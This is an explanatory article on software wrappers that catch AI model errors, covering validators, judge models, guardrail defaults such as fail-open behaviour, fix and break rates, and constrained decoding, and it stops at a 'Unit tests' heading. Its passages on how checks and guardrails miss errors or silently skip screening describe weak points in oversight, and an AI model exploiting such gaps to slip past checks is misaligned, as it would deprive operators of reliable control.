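# Wrapper systems that catch AI model errors, and the failures they add

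## What is a wrapper, and what does it do about an error?

A wrapper is software around an AI model that tries to prevent, catch or repair the model's errors. It can be a few lines of code that test whether a date is real, or a second language model that reads everything the first one writes. The model, its wrapper and the rules that connect them form a composed system, which is what the user deals with. Its error rate can be much higher or lower than the model's own. A check is any step that accepts or rejects an output. Papers and products also use the words validator, verifier, judge and guardrail, without much consistency. Many guardrail products mainly target abuse and leaked personal data, but the same methods handle ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong amount on a bill.

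Engineers were building dependable systems from undependable parts long before language models. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives two examples: fault-tolerant software that runs several versions of a program and follows the majority, and filters that weight each sensor by its estimated uncertainty. The current name, "compound AI systems", comes from a blog post by the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, according to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025). A workshop on the subject, the Compound AI Systems Workshop, was held in 2024.

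Builders moved away from single models partly because of errors and partly because of cost. According to Chen and colleagues, a model on its own produces fluent falsehoods, has no access to events after its training, and can work through only a limited amount of text at once. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, found that a small open model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times more per question. Sending every problem to the large model therefore wastes money on the easy ones. In their three case studies, the headline compound systems were 27% to 71% cheaper than the single large model they replaced, but 2.5 to 4 percentage points less accurate, so a compound system can make more errors than a single model.

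How common such systems are in 2026 depends on what one counts. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that more than 70% of organizations use three or more models, based on monitoring data from more than a thousand of its customers up to March 2026. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 engineers, 87% of respondents use several models together, 26% run several and compare the outputs, and almost half use retrieval (fetching documents for the model to work from). But a company can run three models in three unrelated products, and Datadog also found that 59% of requests to AI agents (programs in which a model takes several steps and uses tools) made only one service call. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting checks. Among the 31 practitioners with deployed agents who answered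 the relevant question, 74% relied on human review, 52% on a model as judge and 42% on rule-based tests. The sample is small, and the figures mix testing before release with checking in use.

### One billing question out of a thousand

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 billing questions for a phone company. One customer switched from a $60 plan to a $30 plan 20 days into a 30-day month, and asks what she owes for that month. Under the company's policy, a cheaper plan starts with the next billing period, so the right answer is $60.

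The model's first draft gives the amount as "about fifty dollars". A format validator, a short program that requires a number in that field, rejects the draft, and the system prompts the model to try again. The model then uses a calculator to compute 60 × 20/30 + 30 × 10/30 = 50. The new amount is properly formatted and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer is still wrong because the company does not split the month.

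Next the system looks up the policy page on plan changes and finds that the draft conflicts with it. The system returns the draft to the model with the relevant passage, and the model changes the amount to $60. A wrong answer that the wrapper makes right in this way is called a fix.

A second model then acts as judge. Suppose it also splits the month, arrives at $50 and rejects the correct answer. The wrapper then sends the question to a stronger, more expensive model, which works from the policy page and answers $60. The customer gets the right figure after at least five model calls. If the stronger model had agreed with the judge, she would have been told $50, and the wrapper would have caused a break, which means turning a right answer into a wrong one.

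### Where a check gets its evidence

Each of these components uses different evidence, which limits the errors it can find. The format validator applies a fixed rule about the shape of the answer, so it accepts both $50.00 and $60.00. The calculator checks the result of a formula but not whether the formula applies. A lookup is only as good as the page it finds, which may be out of date or about a different plan. The judge can comment on anything, but its verdict is only another model's reading of the case.

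LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for building such systems, uses a coarser division in its documentation, between rule-based and model-based guardrails. Rule-based guardrails are fast, cheap and predictable but may miss subtle violations. Model-based ones catch more of those but are slower and more expensive. A check's name does not always show which kind it is. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts checks by what executes them, and applies the scheme to NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework from Nvidia with separate checks on inputs, outputs and facts. A language model from the same family as the guarded model makes the decision in all three, so even the facts check relies on a model's judgment.

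### What happens after a rejection

The effect of a rejection on the user depends on the fallback, which is what the system does next. It can block the answer, ask the model again, repair the text, pass the question to another model or hand it to a person. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, a documentation page for an open-source library of checks, lists more specific options. A developer can raise an error, ask the model again with a note on what failed, correct the output with code, drop only the failing field, withhold the whole output, or correct first and ask again if the correction also fails. One validator in the library corrects output by deleting the sentences it estimates are invented. If the estimate is wrong, the reader loses a true sentence and has no way to notice.

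A wrapper can also log the failure and do nothing else. This is the default according to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, so a developer who installs a check and sets nothing else gets a record of the errors, but the wrapper still lets them all through. Google's screening service, Model Armor, also has a project-wide set-up command that turns on inspection only, and blocking takes a second command, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

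One experiment separates the effect of evidence from the effect of the action. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, gave seven open models counting tasks on a catalogue whose server silently ignored or misapplied part of the request. The server reported success and returned a plausible wrong number. Without any guard, the models passed on a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. The researchers then added a judge model in four settings:

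| Share of faulty runs with a wrong answer | Judge's verdict is advice | Judge's verdict blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has no extra evidence | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge has the results of a consistency test | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The consistency test checks whether the records that meet a condition, plus those that don't, equal the total. To do this, the software sends two more queries and compares the counts. With those results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones. But when its verdict was only advice, the answering model still reported the number in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Blocking without the test results did no better, because the judge had no evidence for its verdict, so the wrapper needed both the results and the power to block.

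Dip and colleagues' own system, SilentGuard, chooses its fallback based on the quality of the evidence. It releases a result that passes every check and repeats a call that fails one. After a second failure, it withholds the result if the failed check is exact, like the adding-up test, but only attaches a warning if the check is a pattern learned from a few earlier responses. It estimates the chance that a learned check rejects a good result as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples on which the check has held. A learned check can block a result only when that estimate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 clean examples. This caution leaves some tasks unanswered, and someone still has to deal with them. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, SilentGuard answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

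### Doing part of the work, or judging it

The calculator in the billing example does part of the work and never rejects anything, so if the model gives it the wrong formula, the error becomes part of the answer. A judge evaluates only finished work. It can't correct a wrong answer, so it has no effect unless the system has a fallback for the answers it rejects.

Gravara and colleagues list eight design patterns for composed systems, most of which either do part of the work or check the result. Retrievers and tool executors (calculators, code interpreters) do part of the work. A router chooses which model will do it, before any answer exists. Verifiers and guardrails check answers, though guardrails may also screen the question. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and answers that a check finds doubtful are sent on to a more expensive model. Samplers and aggregators, which produce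 several answers and then vote or merge, do some of both. The same component can also serve in either role. The policy page can go to the model before it writes or to a check afterwards, and a calculator can recompute a finished bill.

### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

A component that judges has four possible outcomes. Suppose the billing model gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and a single check screens its answers before customers see them.

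| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right answers | 855 reach the customer | 45 false alarms go to the fallback |
| 100 wrong answers | 30 missed errors reach the customer | 70 caught errors go to the fallback |

The missed-error rate is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The term "false positive" can confuse anyone comparing papers, because some papers count an acceptance as the "positive" result and so use the term for a missed error, while others use it for a false alarm.

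Customers experience the delivered error rate, the share of all questions on which a wrong answer reaches them. It depends on both the check and what the system does with the answers the check rejects. If the system blocks them, 30 wrong answers still get through, which is 3%, and 115 questions get no answer. If a stronger model takes over those 115 questions and gets 10 wrong, the rate is 4% and every question gets an answer. If the system logs the rejection but delivers the answer anyway, the rate stays at 10%, the same as without the check.

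A check's missed-error rate can be much higher than its false-alarm rate. Samani and Atkeson discuss an older study by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for a block-stacking puzzle. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so its missed-error rate was 84% and its false-alarm rate was under 2%. In the same study, a conventional program tested GPT-4's plans against the rules of the puzzle and returned its objections for revision, which raised the number of valid plans from 40 in 100 to 88. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform as a judge. They still show why one overall score for a check is not enough, because GPT-4 rarely rejected a valid plan but was close to useless at filtering out invalid ones.

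### When the check itself is down

Checks are software and sometimes stop working. When a check is unavailable, a system that fails open lets answers through, and one that fails closed blocks them. If the billing judge goes down while 50 of the 1,000 questions arrive, a fail-open system sends out 50 unjudged answers, and the judge's missed-error rate during the outage is 100%. A fail-closed system shows those 50 customers an error message instead.

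Vendors differ on what happens when a check cannot run, and the defaults are easy to overlook. Google Cloud warns that its platform skips screening and continues with the request when Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library describes the same default when a check cannot run, for example because the configuration names an invalid model. The library then returns the value that means "no violation", so that value alone does not show whether the check passed or never ran. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, and developers who want an error instead have to turn on "fail-secure". According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* documentation, the Vigil Guard integration fails closed unless the developer changes the setting. *Grading the Graders* describes a compliance gate for print files with four results: pass, fail, skip and a warning that goes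 to a person, where a skipped item does not count as a pass.

### How a wrapper can do harm

A wrapper can also do harm when every part of it is working. The billing question came close to one such harm, a false alarm on a correct $60 followed by a fallback that might have replaced it with $50. Another is that a check can miss the same errors that the model makes. If the judge splits the month the same way the first model did, it will approve $50 whenever the first model proposes it. These are correlated errors, which two components make on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, and they make a second opinion less useful than it appears. Finally, a clerk who used to read every reply may stop once each one arrives marked as checked. This is false assurance, confidence that rises because a check exists and not because the answers are right.

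## When does a check reduce the errors that reach the user?

A wrapper lowers the delivered error rate only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. This depends on five rates. The model has an error rate e, and the check has a missed-error rate m and a false-alarm rate f. The fallback has two error rates because the check sends it both wrong and right answers. It leaves a share w₁ of the rejected wrong answers wrong and makes a share w₀ of the rejected right answers wrong. Usually w₁ is higher, since a question the model got wrong is likely to be hard for the fallback too.

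### Fixes minus breaks

A wrong answer can reach the user in three ways. The check may miss the model's error, or it may catch the error and the fallback may fail as well. Or the model may be right, and a false alarm sends the answer to a fallback that spoils it. Added together, these give the delivered error rate E:

E = e·m + e(1 − m)·w₁ + (1 − e)·f·w₀

Without the wrapper the rate would be e, so the improvement is the fixes minus the breaks:

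e − E = e(1 − m)(1 − w₁) − (1 − e)·f·w₀

The check on the billing assistant misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Suppose its fallback leaves half of the rejected wrong answers wrong (w₁ = 0.5) and makes a fifth of the rejected right ones wrong (w₀ = 0.2). The table compares the original model with a better one behind the same wrapper.

| Per 1,000 questions | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 1% |
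|---|---|---|
| Errors without the wrapper | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the check misses | 30 | 3 |
| Errors caught but not fixed | 35 | 3.5 |
| Right answers broken | 9 | 9.9 |
| Errors delivered | 74 | 16.4 |

With the original model, the wrapper makes 35 fixes and 9 breaks. With the better model, it makes 3.5 fixes and about 10 breaks, so users see more errors than they would from the model alone. The better model makes a tenth as many errors for the wrapper to fix, but the number of right answers exposed to false alarms rises from 900 to 990. Fixes and breaks are equal when the error rate e is about 2.8%. If a company upgrades to a model with a lower error rate than that and keeps the same wrapper, the wrapper will go from reducing errors to adding them.

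*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reduces the condition to two rates. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that end up right, which is (1 − m)(1 − w₁) = 35% for the billing wrapper. The break rate is the share of right answers that end up wrong, which is f·w₀ = 1%. A wrapper helps if its fix rate exceeds its break rate multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, the billing wrapper would have to fix 99% of the model's errors to make up for breaking 1% of its right answers.

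### Measured fix and break rates

The simplest wrapper that can turn a correct answer into a wrong one prompts the model to reconsider. Zhang (2026) tested this on 29 open models without giving them new evidence, in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), in 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference).

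In two of Zhang's cases, the model fixed 35% of its wrong answers, but accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Llama-3.1-8B started with 17% of its GSM8K answers right and gained 25.5 points, although it broke 19% of those right answers. Llama-3.1-70B broke only 5% of its right answers on BoolQ, but it had started with 89% right, so it made 122 fixes and 159 breaks and lost 1.1 points. The tasks differ, but the starting accuracies are enough to explain why one model gained and the other lost. If the starting accuracies were swapped and each model kept its own fix and break rates, the 8B model would lose accuracy and the 70B model would gain it.

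Reitich found a similar reversal with two models working on 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama 3.2 received worked solutions from the weaker Mistral model, it corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 correct ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and made 10 wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The quality of the help and the starting accuracy both changed between the two cases, so both contributed to the difference.

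The break-even error rate is the break rate divided by the sum of the break and fix rates. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over three hard question sets. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. When it looked up evidence, it fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%. The first method reduces errors only when the model is wrong on more than about 15.5% of questions, and the second only when it is wrong on more than about 8.7%. Many product teams would want an error rate below both thresholds before launch.

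Better evidence can greatly lower the break rate. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares models that correct speech transcripts from the text alone with models that also receive the recording. When the models corrected their own drafts, the text-only versions altered 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts, depending on the set of recordings. The versions with audio altered 1.0% to 2.6%. A text-only corrector once changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The size of the gap is uncertain because some of the percentages rest on few error-free drafts and count changes that affect only spelling. Correctors with audio also made fewer repairs to their own drafts, but more to another system's.

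Accuracy before and after a check doesn't show how often the check fixes wrong answers or breaks right ones. In an older test that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reconsidering. That is compatible with no fixes and 8 breaks, or with 9 fixes and 17 breaks. In the first case the wrapper would be useless, while in the second it would be good at fixing errors but would need to be applied only to wrong answers.

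Zhang used a small classifier that looks at the first answer and decides whether to ask for a revision. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the classifier. On Corr2Cause, another model's accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on unseen questions.

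### The check's rates change with the model

The billing table kept m at 30% for both models, which probably overstates the wrapper's benefit. Suppose the original model makes 100 errors, and the check catches all 70 obvious ones but none of the 30 subtle ones. Its missed-error rate is 30%. If a new model makes only the subtle errors, the check misses all of them and the rate rises to 100%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured a shift of this kind by using the same 15 models as both answerers and checkers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves in their solutions, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If the billing check's missed-error rate also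 rose to 83%, the break-even point would rise from 2.8% to 10.5%.

A drop in false alarms partly offsets this. Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers accept right answers somewhat more readily when a stronger model wrote them. Halving the billing check's false-alarm rate would lower the break-even point to about 5.6%, still twice the original figure. The fix rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the weaker models in its tests fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest, though all of these models are now old.

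### Wrappers that only block

A wrapper that blocks every rejected answer makes no breaks, so its delivered error rate is e·m, or 3% for the billing assistant. By this measure almost any blocking check is an improvement, and a program that blocked everything would have a delivered error rate of zero.

A more informative measure is how far a user can trust an answer that passes the check. This is easiest to calculate in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The billing model starts at 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. The check passes 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the odds among delivered answers are 9 × 0.95/0.30 = 28.5 to 1. In general, passing the check multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − f)/m, which is how many times as likely the check is to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If it accepts both equally often, the ratio is 1 and acceptance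 carries no information, even if the check rejects nine answers in ten.

Missed errors affect this ratio far more than false alarms do. Halving m from 30% to 15% doubles the ratio, from about 3.2 to 6.3, while doubling f from 5% to 10% lowers it only to 3.0.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the rule from Bayes' theorem, assuming that the check's mistakes are independent of the model's, given whether the answer is right. This means every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing the check. A single check on a single batch doesn't need the assumption, because the 855 right answers and 30 wrong ones that pass can be counted directly. The assumption matters when someone applies the 30% to a new model or multiplies the ratios of several checks. Two independent checks like this one would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 90 to 1. If the second check misses the same 30 errors as the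 first, the odds get no better than 28.5 to 1. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that such shared blind spots limit the total improvement from adding checks, however many are used.

False alarms leave questions unanswered that the model got right. At a 10% model error rate, 45 of the 115 blocked answers were right. At 1%, the check blocks about 57 answers out of 1,000, and about 50 of those are right, or seven good answers for every bad one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) expresses success as the chance that the check accepts something, times the share of accepted answers that are right. For the original billing model this is 0.885 × 0.966, or 85.5%, compared with 90% for the model alone. With the check, fewer customers get a right answer, but the answers they do get are more likely to be right.

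*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the second factor. It defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the model's own accuracy. The gain is 6.6 points for the original billing model and 0.7 for the better one. This measure fits a system that keeps generating answers until the check accepts one, which has its own problems when the check is imperfect. In a system that stops when the check rejects an answer, the measure leaves out the customers who got no answer.

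### When errors, refusals and delays have different costs

The comparison so far counts all errors equally and ignores the cost of refusals and delays. Suppose a wrong bill costs the phone company $20 in refunds and complaints, a refusal costs $5 because a clerk has to answer, and each use of the fallback costs $1 in delay.

| Cost per 1,000 questions | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
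| No wrapper | $2,000 | $200 |
| Rejected answers go to the fallback | $1,595 | $385 |
| Rejected answers are blocked | $1,175 | $343 |

Blocking is the cheapest option with the original model because this fallback is poor, and 44 of the 115 answers it handles end up wrong. With the better model, both wrappers cost more than they save, and even a perfect, free wrapper could save at most $200.

Delay raises the fallback wrapper's break-even point from 2.8% to 3.8%. For a blocking wrapper, if W is the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a refusal, the break-even error rate is

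f·R / (f·R + (1 − m)(W − R))

This gives 2.3% with the figures above. If a refusal costs $10 instead of $5, the result rises to 6.7%. If a wrong answer costs $200 and a refusal $5, it falls to about 0.2%, and the check is worth keeping even for the better model. The same software can therefore be worth using in front of a payment system but not in front of a help page.

A break may also be worse than an ordinary error, for instance because the company's own software spoiled a correct answer. Zhang includes a weight for breaks and a separate price for computing, but reports results only with breaks and fixes weighted equally and the computing price set to zero. If a break counts three times as much as a fix, the billing wrapper's break-even point rises from 2.8% to 7.9%.

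### Components that stronger models outgrow

If better models leave less to fix, some parts of older wrappers should now be unnecessary. Most of the evidence comes from agents, where researchers call all the software around the model a harness or scaffold. That software includes planning, memory and tools as well as checks, so the results apply only partly to checks.

The AI company Anthropic described one such case in March 2026. An engineer there had built a system for writing whole applications, with a planner, a builder and an evaluator that clicked through the program looking for faults. An earlier version also periodically restarted the builder with a clean memory, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its memory filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into short stages and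 had the evaluator check only at the end.

By then the evaluator was needless overhead on tasks the model did reliably alone, but it still found real faults in harder ones. In a music program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The account is one engineer's judgment of a few builds and has no error counts, so it can't be used to calculate fix and break rates. But it matches the formula's prediction that a check is worthwhile only where the model's error rate on the task is still high.

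Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate request to check their own answers. They suggest that these models already check their answers while working them out. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Phrase counts are a crude measure, though, and the newer models still gained from checks by models from other families.

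*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of harnesses, tested ten models on coding tasks with a minimal harness and with OpenCode, a full commercial-style one. OpenCode's advantage varied with the model and the task. On 300 repairs of reported bugs, it shrank from 6 points (18 extra repairs) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 extra repairs) with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, it was small for the weakest model, larger in the middle, and 0.6 points for the strongest. When the task was to write a whole program from scratch, only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode.

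Hu and colleagues then added components one at a time for the strongest model of each family, again on whole programs. Helpers with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's and reviewing the submission, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helpers with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the score. Compressing the agent's memory also lowered it, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because compression discarded requirements that the agent needed later.

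### Predictions that failed, and components that still pay

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations and proposed that adding cooperating agents brings diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is open to dispute because, as *PACE* (2026) points out, the high and low starting accuracies came from different benchmarks and models, so the effect of accuracy is hard to separate from the effect of the task.

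Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. They registered their plan in advance and compared a single agent with a team of three, with one agent to talk to the customer, one to handle the database and one to advise on policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 points. It did worse even where the single agent was weak and the rule predicted a gain. The policy advisor was meant to prevent wrongful changes to the database but did not measurably reduce them.

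Part of that loss may come from a flawed build. The planning agent never received the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planning agent's orders exactly as written. The team also had a limit on how much text it could generate. Without that limit, it at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the usage. Yang and Shi cite a narrower design that helped on the same airline tasks. Its checkers test an action against the conversation so far, and they raised the share of tasks solved in four out of four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points.

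Starace (2026) registered a prediction in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support it. He ran five models with three scaffolds, one of which included a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied across scaffolds by 28 points excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. On the easier questions, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap between scaffolds. The simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may account for some of the differences.

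Removing components from recent systems has also lowered their scores. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an automated research agent, removed four components one at a time, including one that makes the agent reflect and redesign its experiments. Each removal lowered the average score across three Claude models and ten tasks. *VeriTrace* (2026) removed a component that revises a research agent's working outline. On the queries where revision mattered most, this lowered the score by 4.6 points with a 27-billion-parameter model but by only 1.4 points with a stronger one.

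A check can even become more useful as models improve if the model is also the checker. *Harness-Zero* (2026) had each model review every step of its own work before acting, and compared this with a harness written in code. Self-review scored 1 point higher than the coded harness with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 12 points lower with the small Qwen3.6-35B. Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. A stronger model lowers e in the formula, which leaves fewer errors to fix, but as a reviewer it may also lower f and w₀, so it introduces fewer errors.

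*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that components that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary, whereas those that organize the work or manage what the model has in view may remain useful. Anthropic's memory restarts fit both categories. They managed what the model had in view, but Anthropic used them because one model had a habit of stopping early, and dropped them when that habit disappeared. Anthropic's engineer first tried cutting his system back all at once, but he couldn't match its earlier results or tell which missing part was to blame. He then removed one component at a time and looked at what changed.

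## What can a test, a rule or a proof guarantee?

A mechanical check is a program that applies a fixed rule, such as "this field must hold a number". Its missed-error rate can be zero, but only for the errors that its rule describes. The format validator in the billing example will always stop "about fifty dollars" and will never stop $50. The check's value therefore depends on how many of the user's requirements its author wrote into the rule. A format schema covers very few of them. Business rules and unit tests cover more, and a formal proof can cover all of them if someone has stated the problem correctly.

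### Valid form, wrong values

Software that processes a model's answer is often built to read JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema lists the fields and the type of value each one may hold. A program can check the answer against the schema afterwards, or enforce the schema while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, so the model picks from the rest. The result fits the schema unless the model reaches its output limit before finishing.

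Output that fits a schema can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON from articles, scanned pages and meetings, all supplied as text. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but it got only 79.8% of individual values right, and only 46.9% of its answers were right in every field. If an answer with any wrong field counts as an error, a schema check would have missed roughly 99% of its errors. The best scores by any model on individual values were 83.0% for articles, 67.2% for scanned pages and 23.7% for meetings.

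These scores are harsh because "United States" counts as wrong where the reference answer is "American", and correct values count as wrong if they are in the wrong order. The company that built the benchmark also has its own model in the ranking. But human reviewers found a similar gap in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026). They checked 100 drafts that all fitted their schemas and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

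Enforcing a format can also turn visible failures into invisible ones. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three very small models simple tasks and compared a prompt that asks for JSON with a decoder that enforces it:

| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer that fits the schema | 12.0% | 11.0% |
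| Wrong answer that fits the schema | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Counting only answers that fit the schema, since the next program can't use any others, enforcement lowered the share of correct answers by one point. It changed the errors more. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 38.5% of outputs were malformed, and a wrapper could have blocked or retried them. With enforcement, a format check would have caught nothing, though almost nine outputs in ten were well-formed but wrong. A team that tracked only format errors would have seen an improvement. Models this small fail at most of the tasks anyway, so these percentages are weak evidence about larger ones.

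### Does a forced format make the model worse?

Ray's results also suggest that enforcing a format can make the answer itself worse. In a second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema whether or not the decoder enforced it, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and 48.0% with it. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries produced with enforcement, only the duration was wrong. This looks more like a conflict between the decoder and that field than a general loss of ability.

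Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement cannot hurt if the prompt, the requested format and the model's reasoning all stay the same. Let P be the probability that the model writes the right answer without enforcement, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability it gives to the permitted tokens at each step along the way. When the decoder removes the forbidden tokens, it divides the probability of each remaining one by that step's Z. The right answer's probability becomes

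P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that a rule forbids and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the rule permits the right answer, the scaling cannot make the model less likely to produce it. In tests on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding under equal conditions. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a correct answer as wrong if software cannot extract it.

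The proof also assumes that the reasoning is already finished. Nguyen and colleagues show that constraining the reasoning as well can help or hurt performance. In their tests, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's performance by 6.6% on a set of competition problems.

Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from asking for a format, not from the decoder that enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on three reasoning benchmarks with four formats. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement accounted for 1.6 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy or improved when the prompt asked for a format.

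*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this, since the same Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems when it had to answer in JSON. But Fan's instructions were unusually demanding. At 1,774 characters, they required separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and every step with its verification. Haiku often ran out of space before it finished. An equally detailed prompt that allowed ordinary prose gave 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the space.

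According to Fan, a format reduces accuracy when the task is already near the limit of what the model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the problems that Haiku failed. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

The researchers disagree much more about the cause than about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and apply the format only to the final answer. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss either by letting the model think before it answered or by adding a second pass that only reformatted the answer. Making the model fill in a form immediately is the setting to avoid. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a tool call, the model wrote no reasoning first and its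 accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

### Rules about the answer

A constraint can also rule out answers that have the right form but cannot be correct. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so the decoder allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Constraints of this kind helped more consistently than constraints on format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%.

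A business rule does the same for a company's own answers. Suppose the phone company sells only the $30 and $60 plans and never splits a month. A rule can then require the amount due to be $30 or $60, which blocks the $50 that the format validator and the calculator both let through. Suppose the model gives $50 a probability of 70%, $60 a probability of 20% and $30 a probability of 10%. If the decoder enforces the rule, the probability of the correct $60 rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%, but the probability of the wrong $30 also rises, to 33%.

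The rule does harm when it excludes a correct answer. A customer with a $5 credit owes $55, and the system can't produce that bill however many times it retries. A more exact rule would take the price of the plan in force at the start of the month and subtract any credits. This would leave the model very little to get wrong, but the answer would then depend on the account record and on how the programmer interpreted the policy.

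Rules that test only for consistency fail in a different way, because they can accept wrong answers that are consistent with each other. For example, the adding-up test in Dip and colleagues' experiment would pass two wrong counts that happen to give the right total.

### Unit tests

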